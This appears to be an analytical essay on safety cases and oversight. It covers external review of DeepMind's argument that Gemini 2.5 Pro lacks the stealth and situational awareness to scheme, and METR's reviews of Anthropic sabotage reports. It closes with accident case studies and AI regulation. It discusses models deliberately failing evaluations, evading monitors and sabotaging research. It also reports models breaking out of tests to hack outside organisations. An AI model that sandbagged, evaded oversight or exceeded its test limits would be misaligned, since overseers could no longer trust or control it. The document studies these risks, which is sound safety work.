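The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objects that people who write safety cases, because their job is to argue that a system is safe, tend to collect evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the example of the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had been flying for decades.

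Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed their method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), partly to counter this bias. It requires authors to search systematically for defeaters and to record how they dealt with each one. It also recommends counter-cases, which are full arguments for the opposite of the top-level claim. External reviewers can also help, but they usually arrive after the authors have made up their minds.

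According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is incomplete and does not support its top-level claim until its writers have either refuted each defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining doubt.

Authors can still avoid seriously testing their arguments, for instance by listing only easy objections and dismissing them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore proposes that they record why they dismissed each defeater and what they assumed. A reviewer could then check the reasoning and reopen the question if an assumption later turned out to be false.

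A search that finds no defeaters is weak evidence that a safety case is sound, unless the search would probably have found a defeater if one existed. Developers could test their reviewers by planting a flaw in a safety case, as agencies test airport screeners with mock bombs.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top-level claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it pursued goals that its developers did not intend. In outline, DeepMind argued:

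A misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, so it could not cause severe harm.

DeepMind tested the model on five stealth tasks, which measure its ability to get around oversight, and eleven situational awareness tasks, which measure its ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment. DeepMind concluded that the model did not do well enough on either set to be dangerous.

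Six reviewers, including Bloomfield, examined this argument and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, and together they spent four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0 and, following Leveson's advice, set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for laying out its argument more explicitly than most developers do. The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the reviewers attacked the premises and the evidence for them, and listed 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already noted ten of these in its paper. It said its case would still hold in the near future, but did not estimate how much risk the ten left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

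One of the new objections was that a model might cause severe harm with only stealth or only situational awareness. For example, it might not need situational awareness if its instructions contain the facts it would otherwise have to discover. Suppose we are 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and that these judgements are independent. The chance that the model has what it needs to cause severe harm is then 1% (0.1 × 0.1) if it needs both abilities, but 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) if either is enough.

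The judgements may not be independent, because a model that recognises tests could deliberately fail both sets. If the two judgements were always right or wrong together, the chance would be 10% on either view of what harm requires.

### Can ordinary employees cause severe harm?

DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a model would have to be as good at evading oversight as the most skilled humans. It reasoned that people under "default oversight" cannot cause severe harm, and that AI systems in the company would face oversight at least as strong.

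DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for the premise about people, but the reviewers found neither in the paper. They found only a short paragraph saying that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.

The reviewers answered with two counterexamples in which the harm did not depend on anyone hiding anything. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

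Taken literally, the premise is false if the CrowdStrike outage counts as severe harm, because employees under ordinary oversight caused it. But both cases were accidents, and DeepMind was concerned with a model that causes harm on purpose. DeepMind's argument requires only the narrower premise that ordinary oversight would stop a deliberate saboteur who was not exceptionally stealthy.

The accidents do count against this narrower premise. A reviewer of a software change sees the same code whether the fault in it is deliberate or not, so a saboteur could probably have got the same faults past review. A saboteur could also choose the most damaging fault and the worst moment to introduce it.

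An accident shows that controls sometimes fail, but not how often. CrowdStrike might have stopped 999 dangerous changes for every one it let through. If so, a saboteur's first attempt would nearly always fail, and an employee caught trying would not get a second. A model might get many more attempts, but only if the overseers took its rejected changes for honest mistakes, and disguising them that way requires some stealth. So the accidents refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight "cannot" cause severe harm, but not the claim that a clumsy saboteur would usually fail.

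Incidents like the CrowdStrike outage, which everyone noticed, are also poor evidence about slow sabotage. In one of DeepMind's scenarios, a model sabotages safety research and might have to do so for months without anyone noticing.

A third case, which the reviewers mention only in an appendix, is more relevant to deliberate concealment. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on bets that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had hidden behind fictitious trades. Kerviel meant to make money for the bank, so this was not sabotage either, but he deceived his overseers on purpose. The bank's investigation found that its controls had raised dozens of alerts, which staff had not followed up properly. This suggests that he succeeded more because of weak oversight than exceptional stealth.

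DeepMind's historical evidence is weak too. Few employees want to destroy their company, and those who do may fear prison. Sabotage may therefore be rare because few people attempt it, in which case its rarity is little evidence about whether oversight would stop a determined saboteur. A misaligned model might have the motive and not fear punishment.

### Severe harm, the deployed system and the end of validity

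DeepMind's safety case does not define severe harm, so DeepMind could also reply that the accidents were not severe enough to count. In another paper, DeepMind describes severe harm as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to choose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was below $1 billion, so one of the reviewers' two main counterexamples does not meet their own definition.

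The reviewers also complained that DeepMind provided no model of the deployed system. The safety case covers "internal deployment", but does not specify whether that means DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers drew up their own model with eleven components, including the instructions, memory, tools, monitors and people with the power to intervene. They thought DeepMind had tested only one of these, the language model itself. The other components could make up for abilities the language model lacks. For instance, software that breaks a task into steps could turn actions that each look harmless into a harmful sequence.

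Many of the tests were also similar. In nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks, the model had to realise that it could not finish its work without changing a configuration file. The reviewers concluded that there were effectively about three different tests. They accepted that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the behaviours the tests measured, but found only weak support for the claim that it lacked dangerous stealth or awareness in use.

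Finally, DeepMind did not say what observed behaviour would invalidate the safety case. It expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months, but did not tie this to any measurable condition. The case relies on the models being poor at planning and at understanding their situation, and DeepMind's engineers would be trying to improve both abilities during those months. DeepMind could have written, for example, that the case would lapse if a new version solved six of the eleven awareness tasks, or if staff found a model switching off a monitor.

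Some of these criticisms may be too harsh. The reviewers judged the paper as a justification for deploying a model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose or meant it only as research. They also said the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

### What Google has published since

DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review does not include a reply. Google's later documents differ somewhat, though none of the changes is clearly a response to the review.

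Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published before the review, applied the same argument and tests to the company's next major model. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness tasks and one of four stealth tasks, and Google concluded that it had not reached a critical level of capability. Google added that it did not yet have explicit risk acceptance criteria for this kind of test, so it is unclear what score would have led the company to hold the model back.

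Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review, introduced a lower threshold for models with enough awareness, and enough ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", that Google cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control. This partly answers the objection that top human-level stealth is too high a bar. Before releasing such a model or using it internally in high-risk ways, Google has to judge either that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. Google also reviews the model's security and periodically reassesses the risk, but the framework requires a safety case only at its higher, "critical" levels.

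### Arguing about a finished product

The reviewers' broadest objection was that DeepMind argued only from tests of the finished model. They also wanted evidence about the organisation, such as how it controls changes to its models, who checks the testing software and who can veto a release.

Feakins and colleagues object that researchers tend to write safety cases for advanced AI just before release, and to argue that a model is safe because their tests found nothing wrong. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system is retired. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in testing.

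They add that AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to their success in other industries. That justification fails if the researchers borrow the name and leave out the methods. The result could be "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the developer has already decided. (Such a document can create more confidence than its contents deserve, a problem known as probative blindness.)

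Aircraft engineers know how to design a wing that will bear a given load, but AI developers have no comparable way to ensure that a model has the goals they intend. Evidence of careful development may show only that the developers tried hard, so the safety case has to rely more on tests. Keeping the case up to date would still make it easier to refute, because every incident after release would test its assumptions.

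### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which make similar arguments in ordinary prose. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the model Claude Opus 4.6.

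In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold for concern.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the questions behind that result. The most important one was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen employees who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as fifteen who thought it was 0.1%.

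Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five, reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities, and counted none of them as believing that the model met it, though one had never directly answered the question. METR found no sign of strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Because Anthropic followed up only the alarming answers, the follow-up could only reduce the number counted as believing the model met the threshold. Some of the other eleven might also have changed their minds if Anthropic had asked them again.

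METR also argued that the conclusion did not follow from the evidence. Even if the survey had shown that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, the model might still greatly speed it up. For example, AI systems might write all the code and run all the experiments while people chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR (2026) explains in its announcement of the review that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had had only the original report to rely on.

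METR could ask about much that the reviewers of DeepMind's case had to guess at. In return for this access, METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact METR's review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but outsiders cannot judge a developer fairly from published reviews if the developer can suppress the worst ones. As a safeguard, METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto.

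External review also depends on someone asking for it. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request a review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

### What a defeated safety case shows

When critics defeat a safety case, they show that its argument does not establish its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, as METR thought it was for Opus 4.6. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model could cause severe harm, and a convincing safety case lowers this to 1%. If a critic then shows that the case is worthless, the regulator should go back to 10%. Raising the figure above that would take evidence of danger, such as a rebutting defeater. (A developer's repeated failure to produce a good argument, despite full access and plenty of time, might count as weak evidence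 of this kind.)

The reviewers of DeepMind's case wrote three counter-cases, which challenged its reliance on evaluations, on human oversight and on tests of the product alone. In Assurance 2.0, a counter-case argues for the opposite of the top-level claim, which here would be that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm. The reviewers argued only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, and said explicitly that they were not trying to show that severe harm would occur, so their counter-cases worked as undercutting defeaters.

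Defeating a safety case can be enough to stop a release if the developer has the burden of proof, as the operator of a British nuclear plant does. It can also refute a claim about the oversight regime. If a company says it releases models only when it has a sound safety case, and it releases one based on a case that critics have defeated, its claim is false even if the model never harms anyone.

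## How oversight regimes survive evidence of failure

An oversight regime can survive after critics have refuted its safety case, and even after the disaster it existed to prevent. Sometimes its checks cannot detect the problem, so they keep giving good results until the accident. When a check does find something, the people in charge can explain the result away. After a disaster, they can blame a few individuals and leave the rest of the regime unchanged. They are often sincere and sometimes right, which makes the bad explanations harder to spot.

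### Checks that cannot find a problem

In April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, tested whether the cement in their well was keeping oil and gas out. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe and watched whether it rose again, which would suggest a leak. It rose in all three tests. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect" that nobody had described before, in which pressure in the larger pipe around the drill pipe squeezed it. They then repeated the test on a smaller pipe, where the pressure stayed low, and treated this as a pass although the drill pipe was still at high pressure. The well blew out and 11 people died.

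Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, call a check like this probatively blind, because it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems. They set three conditions:

1. Somebody carries out a specific safety activity at a particular time.
2. Somebody intends or believes that the activity will provide new information about safety.
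3. The organisation's beliefs about safety do not change as a result.

Only the decision-makers' beliefs matter here. An activity can be probatively blind only if it took place and people expected to learn something from it, which rules out skipped tests and safety poster campaigns.

A good test of a safe system also meets the third condition, because it leaves everyone believing what they believed before. The three conditions alone therefore do not separate a blind check from a sound check of a safe system. Rae and Alexander do not define blindness by whether the beliefs are correct, because people can usually judge that only in hindsight. To tell the two cases apart beforehand, we have to ask whether the check would have changed anyone's mind if there had been a problem. This is Mayo's question about severity, and planting a fault is one way to answer it.

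### Four accidents

In their own study, Rae and Alexander got round this difficulty by looking at accidents, where there had certainly been something to find. They chose four whose existing accounts gave beliefs about safety a large role. From official reports and related documents they listed the safety activities that came before each accident, and then tried four other explanations for each activity:

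- Nobody carried it out.
- It did alert people to the danger, but they failed to act effectively.
- Nobody meant it to reveal anything.
- It had no bearing on this accident.

They classified an activity as blind only if none of these fitted. Sixteen activities remained.

Three of the 16 come from Deepwater Horizon: the pressure tests, the laboratory tests of the cement, and an analysis of the blowout preventer, the device for sealing the well in an emergency. The first three laboratory tests found the cement unstable, but the people responsible blamed the tests, and the crew had already pumped the cement into the well when the fourth result arrived. The risk assessment of the blowout preventer's control system alone ran to 472 pages, but the analysis did not consider the way the device eventually failed.

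In January 2013 the batteries on two Boeing 787s failed, one on the ground and one in flight, after a short circuit in one cell spread to others. GS Yuasa, which made the batteries, had tested for this by driving a nail through a cell. It concluded from a single documented test that a short circuit would not spread. That test used a development version of the battery, below the maximum operating temperature. Thales, which designed the subsystem, relied on GS Yuasa's conclusion, Boeing relied on Thales, and the US aviation regulator approved Boeing's analysis. Each review made the conclusion look better supported, although the evidence was still that single test.

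According to Rae and Alexander, the resulting safety assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. Both incidents happened within the first 52,000 hours. Even if the true rate had been a thousand times higher, the chance of two incidents so soon would have been about one in 74,000.

NASA had a different problem with the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in February 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Before the previous shuttle flight, an analysis had found a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. It left out several known losses and assumed that if nobody had recorded a loss, none had occurred. Investigators later put the chance of a loss at 10%, not 1%. (The Basel rules for banks make the opposite assumption, and count a day with missing data as a failure.)

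During Columbia's last flight, engineers ran a computer model that predicted dangerous damage. They thought the model overestimated damage and judged, without much confidence, that the actual damage was acceptable. Much of their doubt was lost as the result passed up to the managers, who took it as confirmation of what they already believed.

In the fourth case, a risk assessment made officials less aware of a danger. In 2009 the Australian government began paying for home insulation, and four installers died, two of them from electric shocks after metal staples were used with reflective foil. At a meeting that February, before the work began, industry representatives had told officials about similar deaths in New Zealand. Officials and consultants then held workshops to identify the programme's risks, but the risk register they completed in April left out training and workplace safety. Later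 audits covered fewer than 1% of installations at first and were aimed mainly at fraud.

### Why people miss or dismiss the problem

Rae and Alexander distinguish four ways these checks failed to change beliefs. People overlooked the hazard, blamed a bad result on the test, examined bad news more critically than good news, or left out the uncertainty when they summarised the findings. Anthropic did the third in its survey about Claude Opus 4.6, when it followed up only the alarming answers.

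They also suggest seven conditions that encourage blindness. One is a strong prior belief in safety. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, a ceremony on the rig celebrated seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. Others include caring more about compliance than about risk, treating a clean result as success, and having no time or money to fix any problems a check finds. If a launch date is fixed, for example, an engineer who finds a fault creates a problem for everyone, so it is easier to believe that the test was faulty.

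These conditions are hypotheses, as Rae and Alexander acknowledge. They accepted the causal claims in the accident reports and assumed that people had acted reasonably on what they believed. Without that assumption, one cannot tell from a manager's actions alone whether he sincerely thought the foam was harmless or knew the danger and went ahead anyway. Parts of the Columbia report suggest that managers knew the danger, in which case those activities would not belong in the blind category. Rae and Alexander found no direct evidence for that reading, but the classification still depends on a judgement about what people were thinking.

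The study also cannot show how common blindness is, because all four cases ended in accidents and Rae and Alexander do not report how many activities they ruled out. They believe that the same conditions exist in many, perhaps most, organisations that run safety-critical systems. If so, the conditions cannot explain accidents by themselves, because most of these organisations do not have a disaster in a given year. Rae and Alexander recommend a better test, which is to follow ordinary safety activities and count how often they lead to a significant change in a design or operation.

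An AI developer could count how often its own safety reviews change anything. If 40 reviews in a row had changed nothing, either the models had no problems or the reviews were missing them. Planting a flaw to see whether a review catches it would help show which.

### Four ways to disown a meltdown

After an accident, nobody can deny that there was a problem to find. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Experts had assured the public for decades that the calculated chance of a meltdown was negligible, but most countries kept relying on the same kind of calculation after the accident. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, asks how these calculations kept their credibility, and finds four defences in what officials, experts and journalists said afterwards.

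After the Fukushima accident, defenders could say that the risk calculation had not been wrong, because the plant was never supposed to survive such a large tsunami. Engineers design a reactor to withstand hazards up to a stated size, called its design basis, and the tsunami exceeded it. The American Nuclear Society even suggested that Fukushima "could actually be considered a 'success'". Downer replies that choosing a realistic design basis is part of assessing the risk. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's supervisor could have used the same defence, since the housing crash was worse than the scenario in its stress test.

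The tsunami was not especially improbable. Geologists knew that a similar one had struck the area in 869, and according to *In the shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014), the data suggested about one every thousand years. At that rate, a plant that operates for 40 years has about a 4% chance of experiencing one.

Commentators argued that the Fukushima accident had no bearing on other plants because the reactors were old, or because Japanese regulators and culture were to blame. But an American company had designed the reactors, and 23 of the same type were operating in the United States. Regulators had reviewed them repeatedly, with updated methods, and declared them safe.

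This defence has a long history. In 1983 the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote that the Soviet RBMK reactor made a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania "practically impossible". Three years later, an RBMK at Chernobyl exploded. Western officials then called the explosion "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident".

**People broke the rules.** The plant's operator, TEPCO, had covered up safety breaches for years, and the report to Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made. Downer accepts that misconduct probably contributed. However, people break rules in every large organisation, so a calculation that assumes they never do is wrong in the same way as one that underestimates earthquakes. Rules are also incomplete, and operators often have to use their own judgement in an emergency. Amazon also defended itself by blaming people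 when it attributed the Kiro outage to user error.

**The fault is now fixed.** Regulators around the world reviewed their plants and promised to learn from the accident. Downer grants that this improves assessments but points out that nobody knows by how much. Engineers who have corrected their tsunami estimates may still have missed the hazard that causes the next meltdown.

Each defence could be right in a particular case, and Downer says that regulators, like scientists, should not abandon a method at the first sign of trouble. The problem arises when people can choose freely among the four, because almost any accident involves an unusual event, an unusual plant, a broken rule or a repairable fault. Anyone who accepts all four defences without further evidence never has to admit that the calculations are unreliable.

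### The claimed rate and the record

The French manufacturer Areva told a British regulator that its new EPR reactor would suffer core damage about once in 1.6 million years of operation. The table compares this with a figure often cited before 2011 for existing reactors, and with two estimates Downer cites from the historical record.

| Source of the figure | Years of operation per accident, for one reactor |
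| --- | --- |
| Areva's claim for the EPR | 1,600,000 |
| Common figure for existing reactors before 2011 | 100,000 |
| First historical estimate | 3,000 |
| Second historical estimate | 1,300 to 3,600 |

By the second estimate, serious meltdowns have been about 28 to 77 times as frequent as the figure for existing reactors implied. They have been about 440 to 1,230 times as frequent as Areva's figure implies, but that comparison is unfair to Areva because its claim is about a new reactor and the record comes from older ones.

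The gap between the calculated and recorded meltdown rates is too large to be explained by the small number of accidents or the way people count them. Defenders of the calculations can say that a handful of accidents is too few to estimate a rate, and Downer agrees that small numbers matter. The count also depends on whether Fukushima is treated as one meltdown or three. But even if bad luck had made the record look ten times worse than the true rate, meltdowns would still be about three to eight times as frequent as the older figure implied.

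The reply that reactors differ is better, because the EPR has safety features that the Fukushima reactors lacked and may well be much safer. But if other reactors' records don't apply, the EPR, like any new design, has almost no record to support Areva's number. By the 3/p rule, it would take about 9,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or a hundred EPRs running for 90 years, to support the claim that EPRs have fewer than one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years. Supporting Areva's figure of one per 1.6 million would take 4.8 million reactor-years.

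Some of the repairs were real too. In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to meet new standards for power outages and for the pools that hold used fuel. Downer calls the changes modest and notes that the orders were "immediately effective" but gave operators until the end of 2016. He also argues that such repairs can never guarantee perfect safety. That is true, but a regulator who claims only that a plant now copes better with a power cut can be right without having found every other flaw.

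Downer accepts that airliners are reliable, which matters because his own position would be suspect if no evidence could satisfy him. He objects to the nuclear calculations because no country would tolerate enough meltdowns to learn from them as the aviation industry learned from its crashes.

### Blaming the auditors and keeping the audit

When people break the rules, blame often falls on named individuals. After Chernobyl, a Soviet court sent the plant's director and five other staff to prison. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in the 1990s that auditing survives its scandals similarly. If a company collapses soon after its auditors approved its accounts, people blame those auditors for being careless or corrupt and never question auditing itself, and the usual remedy is more auditing.

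The public expects auditors to detect fraud and warn of collapse, which is more than auditors promise. Power thought this gap benefits auditors, who can charge fees that reflect the high expectations, and regulators, who can appear to have an industry under control. He also wrote that "audit success or failure is never a public fact".

Maltby (2007) objects in *There is no such thing as audit society* that Power never defines auditing. Power treats financial, medical and environmental audits as versions of one idea, and says that what they involve matters less than how people use the idea, so he can count almost anything as an example. Maltby mocks this by adding a personal trainer's audit of a client's muscles and a school project in which children audit their snacks.

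She also thinks Power forgets the people who would gain from audits that worked, such as employees and creditors who could have cut their losses if warned in time. She gives two examples that do not fit his picture. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after failing to detect the fraud at Enron, so at least one audit failure was very public. In 1997, an audit that Nike had paid for revealed lethal dangers to workers at a factory in Vietnam, so an audit can produce bad news for the client.

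Andersen's collapse counts against Power's claim that failure is never public, but it fits his claim about blame fairly well, because one firm disappeared and Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave auditors more work. The Nike case is harder to reconcile with his view that published environmental audits are a way to gain legitimacy without revealing much, although one revealing audit isn't enough to establish how often audits reveal anything.

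Maltby also points out that anyone who defends auditing against Power risks looking gullible or dependent on the reassurance audits provide, so disagreement can seem to confirm his diagnosis. Popper made the same complaint about Adler. Power later conceded that his claims needed more evidence. Rice and Weber's study of internal control reports provides the right kind of evidence, because it gives a failure rate for a defined type of check, and that rate is too high to blame on a few bad auditors.

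Sometimes a few individuals are to blame for a failure, in which case performance should improve once they leave. The US government reassigned the TSA's acting head after the 2015 airport tests, but screeners reportedly still failed most of the later tests. This suggests the acting head was not the main problem, though a new head may need more than two years to improve an agency.

### When a repair is legitimate

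Replacing the person in charge and seeing whether failures continue is a simple version of a test that the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed for scientific theories. Scientists can always save a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption, as the Duhem-Quine problem implies, and Lakatos did not want to forbid this. He considered a change legitimate if the revised theory predicts something new that could turn out to be false, and successful if some of the new predictions come true. If scientists only keep adjusting a theory to fit results they already have, the theory is what he called degenerating.

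By this test, the astronomers who proposed Neptune and those who proposed Vulcan both made legitimate repairs because they said where to look for the planet, but only Neptune was found.

The excuse that Chernobyl was "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident" predicts nothing as it stands and only removes an embarrassing case from the record. On a charitable reading, it claims that reactors of Western design, under competent regulators, would not melt down. That claim can be tested. Three Mile Island had already counted against it in 1979, and it proved false in 2011, when reactors of American design melted down at Fukushima, in a country with an excellent reputation for engineering. Some commentators then called Fukushima a Japanese accident. Each excuse limited the claim of safety to fewer reactors, without predicting anything that would show the remaining ones to be safe.

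Boeing's redesign of the 787 battery was a more testable response to failure. After two battery incidents, Boeing enclosed the battery in a steel box that vents smoke out of the aircraft. Its earlier safety case had relied on a short circuit staying within one cell. Boeing now claimed that even if a cell failed badly, there would be no fire and the smoke would go outside. The next failure could have refuted this. In January 2014 a cell vented in a 787 parked in Tokyo, the smoke went outside, and there was no fire. One contained failure is weak evidence about how often the box will work, but it did test the claim. If Boeing had promised only to supervise its suppliers more closely, the same event would not have shown whether the reform had worked.

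The test also applies to excuses for AI systems. If Mythos 5 attacked a real software project only because it believed its target was simulated, it should have stopped once it had clear evidence that the target was a real person. It did not stop in the UK AI Security Institute's replays, which contradicts that excuse.

Lakatos did not specify how long to wait for a new prediction to come true, and critics have complained that his test therefore never obliges anyone to give up a research programme. Scientists can perhaps wait indefinitely, but a regulator has to decide whether a plant may stay open. It can set a deadline and choose predictions that do not take 9,000 reactor-years to check. At Fukushima, workers had to borrow torches from nearby homes to read the gauges, and the emergency plans did not mention cooling the core with seawater. A regulator that says its plants can now cope with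 a long power cut could simulate one without warning and check whether the staff have working cooling equipment in place within a stated number of hours.

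## What AI laws and company safety frameworks would count as failure

A regulator who sets deadlines and makes predictions before an accident makes failure harder to excuse afterwards. Some laws on the most capable AI models now do part of this, and the companies that build the models have published safety frameworks with their own thresholds. For each law or framework, we can ask what observation would show a failure, who may declare it, and what happens then.

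### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to the European Commission, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and its power to enforce them began a year later.

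Article 55 does not specify how much risk is too much. Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other experts drafted. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, although following the Code is not conclusive proof.

The Code requires something close to what Popper demanded. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must also list "the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification" would cease to hold. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case complained that the safety case had no such list.

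The company writes the list itself, which weakens the requirement. It could list a vague condition, such as "if the model's capabilities change significantly", instead of a testable one, such as "if the model solves six of these eleven tasks". If a listed condition occurs, the company has to update its report within "a reasonable amount of time". It has to restrict or withdraw the model only if it then finds the risk unacceptable, so the company is still the first to judge whether its own model is too risky. The AI Office sees the full report, but the public gets a summary at most.

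Signatories also have to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimate when their models will pass the next one. These estimates are dated predictions, which are rare in AI governance. If a company gives a 90% chance that none of its models will reach the next tier before 2028, and one reaches it in March 2027, the AI Office has a reason to distrust the company's other forecasts. But under the Code, companies can also describe the size of a risk with words such as "moderate", which no specific outcome would contradict.

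The deadlines for reporting incidents are the easiest part to check. A company has two days to report that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is sensible, because US companies that disclosed weak accounting controls seem to have fared worse than those that did not disclose theirs.

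### The first enforcement

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. If the Code applied to the incident, the Commission would need only two dates to check whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline: when OpenAI learned that its models were involved, and when it reported the breach.

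The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Euronews reported that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests (cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission has asked how many incidents there were, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

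In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

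The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply, and some lawyers think it doesn't, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports the Commission to some extent, because signatories accept that they should manage risks during development as well as after release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law. If these lawyers are right, a model could hack an outside company during a test without its developer breaching Article 55, even if everyone agreed that the hack happened and was serious.

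The AI Office also needs people who can judge the answers it gets. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the campaign group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

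### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Large developers must write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe.

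SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. The Attorney General can check those promises if they are specific, but enforcement also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. A company that promises to test its models "regularly," rather than every three months, can hardly be late. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

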